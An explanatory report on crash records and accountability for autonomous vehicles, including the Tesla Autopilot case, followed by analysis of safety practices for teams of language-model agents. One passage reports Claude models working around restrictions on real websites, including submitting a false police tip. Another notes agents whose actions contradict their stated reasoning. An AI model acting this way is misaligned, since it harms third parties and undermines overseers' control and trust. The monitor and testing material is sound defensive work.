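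After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to produce a video of what the car's systems detected and commanded. Starting in May 2023, Benavides's family and Angulo requested the crash data. Tesla searched its servers by the numbers that normally identify a car's computer and its trip, found nothing, and said the car had never sent a complete snapshot.

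In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Electrek (2025) reported that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy.

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along and had been negligent in failing to find it. Electrek accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data, but Bloom found that the evidence did not show wilful withholding or an attempt to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs and refused to decide the case against it as a punishment. A later Electrek article mentions sanctions for "willful" violations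 in October 2025, but these appear to come from another lawsuit, in which a judge rejected Tesla's claim that it could not find test incident reports.

The plaintiffs also said other log data would show that Tesla's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet (about 107 metres) away. At 100 km/h, the car would have taken nearly four seconds to cover that distance. If they were right, the log helps distinguish a failure to detect the SUV from a failure to respond to it.

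In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025)). About $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation, and $200 million was punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and in July several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

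The plaintiffs obtained the snapshot only after more than five years, and only because the police had kept the car's computers and outside experts could read them. A record that only the company can find gives victims little protection, even if the company is merely careless.

### What the law requires

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The version that applied to Cruise required a report within one day of learning of the crash and an update on the tenth day. NHTSA relaxed this in June 2025, giving companies five days for serious crashes and letting them report many minor ones monthly. The order requires an account of the crash but doesn't specify which internal data a car must record.

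United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, requires a recorder in cars with automated lane keeping, a level 3 system. It logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving. In the late-braking example, such a recorder would show that the system was on and had braked, but nothing about the threshold or the fence. Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, which save basic data such as speed and braking around a crash. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in general, which includes data storage.

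The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle safety law, but it calls on the EU to take these requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. For other high-risk systems, the duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 or August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

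None of these rules requires all the records in the braking example, so what investigators can find out still depends largely on what each company chooses to keep.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and blame

Keeping more complete records can put people's privacy at risk. A robotaxi's cameras film passengers and everyone it passes, and a company that keeps the footage for years could use it, lose it or have to hand it to the police. Protecting privacy can also slow an investigation. A contractor at the Cruise crash photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but was told to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Restricting who could open the pictures would have protected her without delaying the upload.

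Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Exponent's published analysis hides parts of Cruise's design and even which direction the woman was moving when the other car hit her. Koopman had to assume that the hidden parts did not contradict the rest. An independent investigator with full access could check that assumption without publishing the design.

Limited storage forces companies to choose which data to keep. If a car's sensors produce one gigabyte a second and the car drives ten hours a day, it produces 36 terabytes a day, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars produces 36 petabytes. Keeping only the 30 seconds before and after each alarm takes 60 gigabytes per alarm, but it loses the data from events the car failed to notice, which may be the most important ones. Intermediate outputs are much smaller. At one megabyte a second, they take 36 gigabytes a day for each car, so a company could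 keep them for every trip and save raw data only for the moments around alarms and complaints and for a random sample of ordinary driving.

A more troubling objection is that detailed logs may direct blame at the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people blame the nearest human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver. Logs can make this worse because they record an operator's late button press to the millisecond but not managers' decision to double the number of cars per operator. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged Uber's test operator but not the company. The operator deserved some of the blame, but the NTSB had also faulted Uber's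 supervision.

Records can also shift blame back towards managers. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission in Cruise's one-day report to a paralegal who worked with little oversight. Koopman points out that, according to the same investigation, internal messages show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft that omitted the dragging. If a company keeps such messages, along with records of its staffing decisions and release approvals, it is harder to blame only the most junior person involved.

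### Testing whether records help

An experiment with planted faults could test whether fuller records help investigators find the right cause. An outside group would change a threshold, a map or a model version in a simulated fleet of cars and produce 60 incidents. Some teams of investigators would get the full records, and others only the sensor data and the car's commands. A few incidents should have two causes, and a few should have no planted fault, to catch teams that always blame a single model. If the full records did not help teams identify more causes correctly, companies would have little reason to pay for them.

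Retrieval is easier to test. A regulator could choose 59 random trips from the past six months and ask for the complete record of one moment in each. If the company delivered all 59 within a week, the regulator could be 95% confident that the company can do so for at least 95% of trips. Tesla's failed search suggests that this test would be worthwhile even for a company that records a lot of data.

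An outside body could test accountability by holding a sealed copy of the data from every serious crash and comparing it with the company's written report. It would mainly need to measure how often reports leave out a material fact, and whether this happens less once companies know that someone will check.

Showing that records improve safety would take longer. Regulators could introduce a logging requirement in different cities at different times. After a company says it has fixed a failure, they could count how often that failure recurs per thousand encounters with the same situation. If failures recurred as often in cities with full logging as in cities without it, the records would not be making the cars safer, though they might still help courts assign blame.

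## Do the practices carry over to teams of language-model agents?

SEI's practices are meant for AI systems in general, but they date from 2019, before teams of language-model agents were common. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads the situation, chooses an action such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and chooses again. In a team, several agents divide the work and send one another messages. For example, a laboratory might use three agents to prepare chemical samples. The first reads the written procedure, the second calculates quantities and the third sends commands to a robot arm.

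The agents exchange free text, so the second can write "use 50 of the stock solution" and leave the third to guess whether that means microlitres or millilitres, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Apollo's traffic-light detector, by contrast, could pass on only boxes and scores. The agents also decide the order of the work as they go, so engineers can't know in advance what path a message will take. All three may run the same model with different instructions, in which case they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

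Finally, the model often belongs to an outside supplier, who can change or withdraw it. A later version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) leaves Claude Sonnet 3.7 out of two of its six sets of tests because Anthropic had retired the model in February 2026.

### Why teams fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read the logs of more than 150 runs by five open-source systems, most of which did programming or mathematics. They grouped the failures into types without a list prepared in advance. Three people then labelled the same runs independently. Their agreement was poor at first (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the researchers revised the definitions of the types until it reached 0.88. A language model that agreed fairly well with the experts (0.77) labelled further runs. The published dataset,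 *MAD*, now has 1,642 runs.

The result was a list of 14 types of failure in three categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures, first 200 or so runs | Share of failures, 1,642 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats finished steps or doesn't recognise when to stop | 42% | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for missing information, or acts against its own reasoning | 37% | 32% |
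| Verification | The team stops too early or checks its result badly | 21% | 24% |

Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve these problems, citing Perrow's point that an organisation of capable people can still fail badly if its structure is flawed. But changing the roles and structure of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, improved its results by only 15.6%, and they concluded that simple fixes are not enough. Their systems ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the study could not show which failures a much stronger model would avoid.

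Later work gives their view some support. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reported that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight models on tasks where they lost nothing by helping a teammate. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue.

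The shares in the table are rough, because model judges miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for hidden failures in 1,828 runs, and two people rechecked 45 of them. They found 21 more failures in 11 of those runs, but only five were on both people's lists. More than half of all the runs also came from Cemri and colleagues' 2025 collection, so the results mostly describe older agents.

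### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving every arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and programming.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra reasoning turns | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
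|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent: agents work alone and a program joins their answers | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised: agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised: a coordinator assigns work and checks it | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid: a coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

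The figure of 17.2 measures error amplification, which Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* formally defines as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The researchers estimated it from the text the agents produced. The paper also describes error amplification more broadly, as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A team's failure rate would matter more to anyone relying on it. The last column, calculated from the completion rates, shows that independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as one. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team to single-agent failure rates at 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the amplification estimated from the agents' text did not significantly predict success by itself once they accounted for their other measurements.

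The independent teams had an unusual handicap, because the program that joined their answers never compared those answers. Their results are therefore weak evidence about teams that vote.

The type of task mattered much more than the averages suggest. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, centralised teams completed 63% of tasks and single agents completed 35%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. Some teams assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

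Teams rarely helped when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study, Kim and colleagues call this threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. Their best models were from 2025, and newer models exceed 45% on many more tasks, so fewer tasks will justify a team if the rule still holds. SEI's advice to confirm that a problem needs AI extends naturally to confirming that it needs more than one agent. However, the study measured completed tasks, and a second agent that never raises the completion rate could still be worth having if it stops a dangerous action.

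### Typed messages and limited permissions

For agents, the first step toward loose coupling is to replace free text with typed messages, whose fixed fields ordinary code can check. The second agent in the laboratory would have to send a substance, an amount, a unit and the step of the procedure it was following. A message without a unit would go back to the sender. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* provides some evidence that fixed procedures help. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models held back by a lack of competence. However, several capable models withheld useful information even though they gained nothing by it, and small incentives to share worked better for those models.

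A typed message can still be wrong. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examined failed runs on puzzles that required teamwork, and in many of them agents stated counts or moved through a maze without confirming the facts first. A field for the amount would still accept a wrong amount. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among agents that worked in sequence to estimate probabilities. In one case, the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Messages could include a source for each fact, but something would still have to check the source.

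Permissions are more dependable because they don't rely on understanding the messages. The laboratory could let only the third agent command the robot, limit each transfer to 100 microlitres and bar every agent from ordering chemicals. Ordinary code can enforce all three rules. If the third agent mistook microlitres for millilitres, the transfer limit would block the command.

Fewer channels between agents may help too. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages, was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which also let agents message one another directly.

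Neither measure makes the model easy to replace. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that different models fail in characteristic ways. A new model could send valid messages and still make a new kind of mistake, much as a new traffic-light classifier could meet its contract and still disrupt the planner.

### Checks before an action takes effect

Errors add up along a chain of agents. If each of five agents introduces a serious error in 5% of tasks, independently of the others, the final result will contain at least one in about 23% of tasks. A check after each agent that catches 80% of new errors would reduce this to about 5%. But if the checker runs the same model as the agents and catches only 30%, the figure would still be 16%.

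Discussion can also lead agents to abandon correct answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a team in which one agent gave up a correct view because the others criticised it. Agents can propose and criticise, but the last check before a physical action should work differently from the agents it is checking.

LabGuard is a detailed attempt to build such a check for laboratory robots. The difficulty is that laboratories write their safety rules for people. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn these rules into monitors as follows:

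1. The system receives a written rule. The guidance for hydrochloric acid, for example, might say "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas.
2. A language model converts the rule into a record with six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the robot actions it covers, the condition to test, the severity and the response. Here the actions are pouring, transferring and mixing, the condition is that the destination must not already hold an incompatible substance, and the response is to block the action.
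3. A program rejects incomplete records and unknown substances. It turns the remaining records into monitors by filling in ready-made checks from a library.
4. Before each robot action, the relevant monitors compare it with the current contents, volume and temperature of the containers. They let it proceed, modify it or block it.

The language model finishes running before the robot moves, so a chemist could review every record in advance. That would be impossible if a model judged each action during the experiment.

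Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from manuals, hazard statements, reference works and experts, and reworded them to produce 812 examples. They trained a fairly small model on these and tested it on rules from sources it had not seen. In their main result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors built by the untrained model to 23.8% with monitors built by the finished system. This comparison does not measure how much safer monitors make a robot than having none. The untrained model was also a weak baseline, since a simple program that searched the rules for word patterns produced monitors with an unsafe rate of 34.2%.

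A second test is more informative. It used 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Word patterns | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 | 7 |
| Correct records written by people | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 scenarios. Sixteen needed kinds of monitor that its library did not have, such as one that tracks reactions that give off heat, so it would have missed them even with perfect translation. It would have caught the other 13 if the model's records had been correct. A laboratory could catch many of those 13 by having people correct the records, but catching the 16 requires someone to notice that the library doesn't cover a kind of danger, as with hazards that nobody included in a safety analysis.

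Yang and colleagues also attached the monitors to a robot controller in a simulated laboratory. The monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases and did not reduce the share of tasks the robot completed. The violation counts in this test came from the safety layer's own log, so they would omit any danger the monitors could not detect. A separate pouring test used an independent judge of the outcome. With the full system, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. Most of the gain came from a filter on the robot's position and speed, which does not involve language.

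The experiment ran in simulation, where the monitors had exact information about each container. In a real laboratory, they may not know that an unlabelled flask contains bleach. The robot's controller was a single model trained to imitate demonstrations, so the experiment tested the monitors but not a team of agents. Unlike a Simplex design, LabGuard also has no verified controller to take over. Blocking a transfer is usually safe, but stopping halfway through a reaction that needs cooling may not be.

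### Removing access after a failure

Monitors will sometimes miss a harmful action, and the operator then needs a mitigation that doesn't depend on recognising the next one. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this unacceptable.

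Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's decision to stop freeway trips, this was a blunt response that worked even if the company had not yet understood every cause. However, evaluators learn less about how a model behaves on the live internet when they test it offline. Pausing is generally easier for agents that work with text than for a car in traffic, so operators of such agents have less excuse for leaving access open while they investigate.

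### Saved states and action logs

Recording a team of agents takes little storage. The logs that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines, which is under a megabyte at 50 characters a line. A company can therefore keep every message, whereas a robotaxi operator has to discard most of its sensor data.

Restoring a saved state is harder because it doesn't undo what has happened in the outside world. Suppose the laboratory's computer crashes just after the robot has poured the acid, and the engineers restore the agents from a checkpoint made a minute earlier. The agents' saved history doesn't include the pouring, so they order it again. To prevent this, the system can number each action and log it before the robot moves, and the robot can refuse any number it has already carried out. Actions that cannot be safely repeated or reversed therefore need a log as well as a checkpoint.

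If a supplier withdraws a model, investigators can no longer repeat a run that used it, even if its version number was recorded. The saved messages and tool results are then the only evidence. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes stricter records. A joint step would take effect only after every component involved had agreed and a supervising component had checked the shared conditions. The system would store each commitment with the evidence for it, and a new version of a model would be bound by the old version's commitments. Gopinath uses the proof checker Lean to prove that the rules are compatible with one another, but leaves open how to show that real software and its effects match the mathematical model.

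Even complete logs don't make it obvious which agent or step was at fault. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators read the full record of each failed run and named the agent responsible and the decisive step. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect. Annotating runs automatically is also difficult. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude annotated 96 runs and reported high confidence for only 38.

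Investigators should also treat a log of commands and their results as better evidence of what happened than an agent's explanation. In about 14% of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' first analysis, an agent's action did not match its stated reasoning.

### Tests of the whole workflow

Testing each agent separately is not enough. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interaction can make an agent's existing failures more or less common and create new ones. Tests also have to check more than whether a run finished. *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often end without an error message.

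The agents may act differently each time, so each test needs many runs. If the laboratory's team confuses its units in one run out of 20, engineers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Published comparisons are often much too small for this purpose. On two of their benchmarks, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, so those results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

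Engineers can learn more from each run by causing faults on purpose. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a method that introduces 15 kinds of fault by changing an agent's instructions, rewriting its answers or misdirecting its messages. The faults include lost memory, ambiguous roles and blind trust in another agent. In the laboratory, engineers could change "microlitre" to "millilitre" in the second agent's message and count how often the robot acts on the error. Unlike Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2, this would directly measure how often a mistake reaches the final result. The team should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model and, if the supplier allows it, keep using the old version until the new one passes.

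People also have to judge whether the tests and limits are the right ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses Cemri and colleagues' three categories to suggest that human judgement belongs in each agent's instructions, at the handoffs between agents, and in the criteria for calling the work finished. In the laboratory, a chemist could approve the procedure and the list of monitors, see any message that failed a check, and decide what counts as a correctly prepared sample. This would take far less time than approving every movement of the robot.

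### Which practices transfer

Limited permissions, action logs and repeated tests of the whole workflow transfer directly, because they depend on what a system does and not on how its components produce their output. Engineers have to replace interface contracts with typed messages for the format, separate checks of the content, and new tests of the whole team when the model changes. Checkpoints need action numbers and a way to compensate for actions that cannot be undone. Monitors transfer where engineers can define the danger in terms of something measurable, such as the contents of a flask. For an agent that writes to strangers or files reports, nobody has a measurable limit equivalent to a minimum following distance, so engineers have to rely more on restricting its access.

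There is much less evidence that these measures prevent injuries when a team of agents controls physical equipment. LabGuard tested monitors on a simulated robot with a single controller, while Kim and colleagues tested teams on office, programming and game tasks where failures hurt nobody. A useful next experiment would be to connect a team of agents to a simulated laboratory, introduce the same faults with and without each safeguard, and have an independent judge count the dangerous outcomes.
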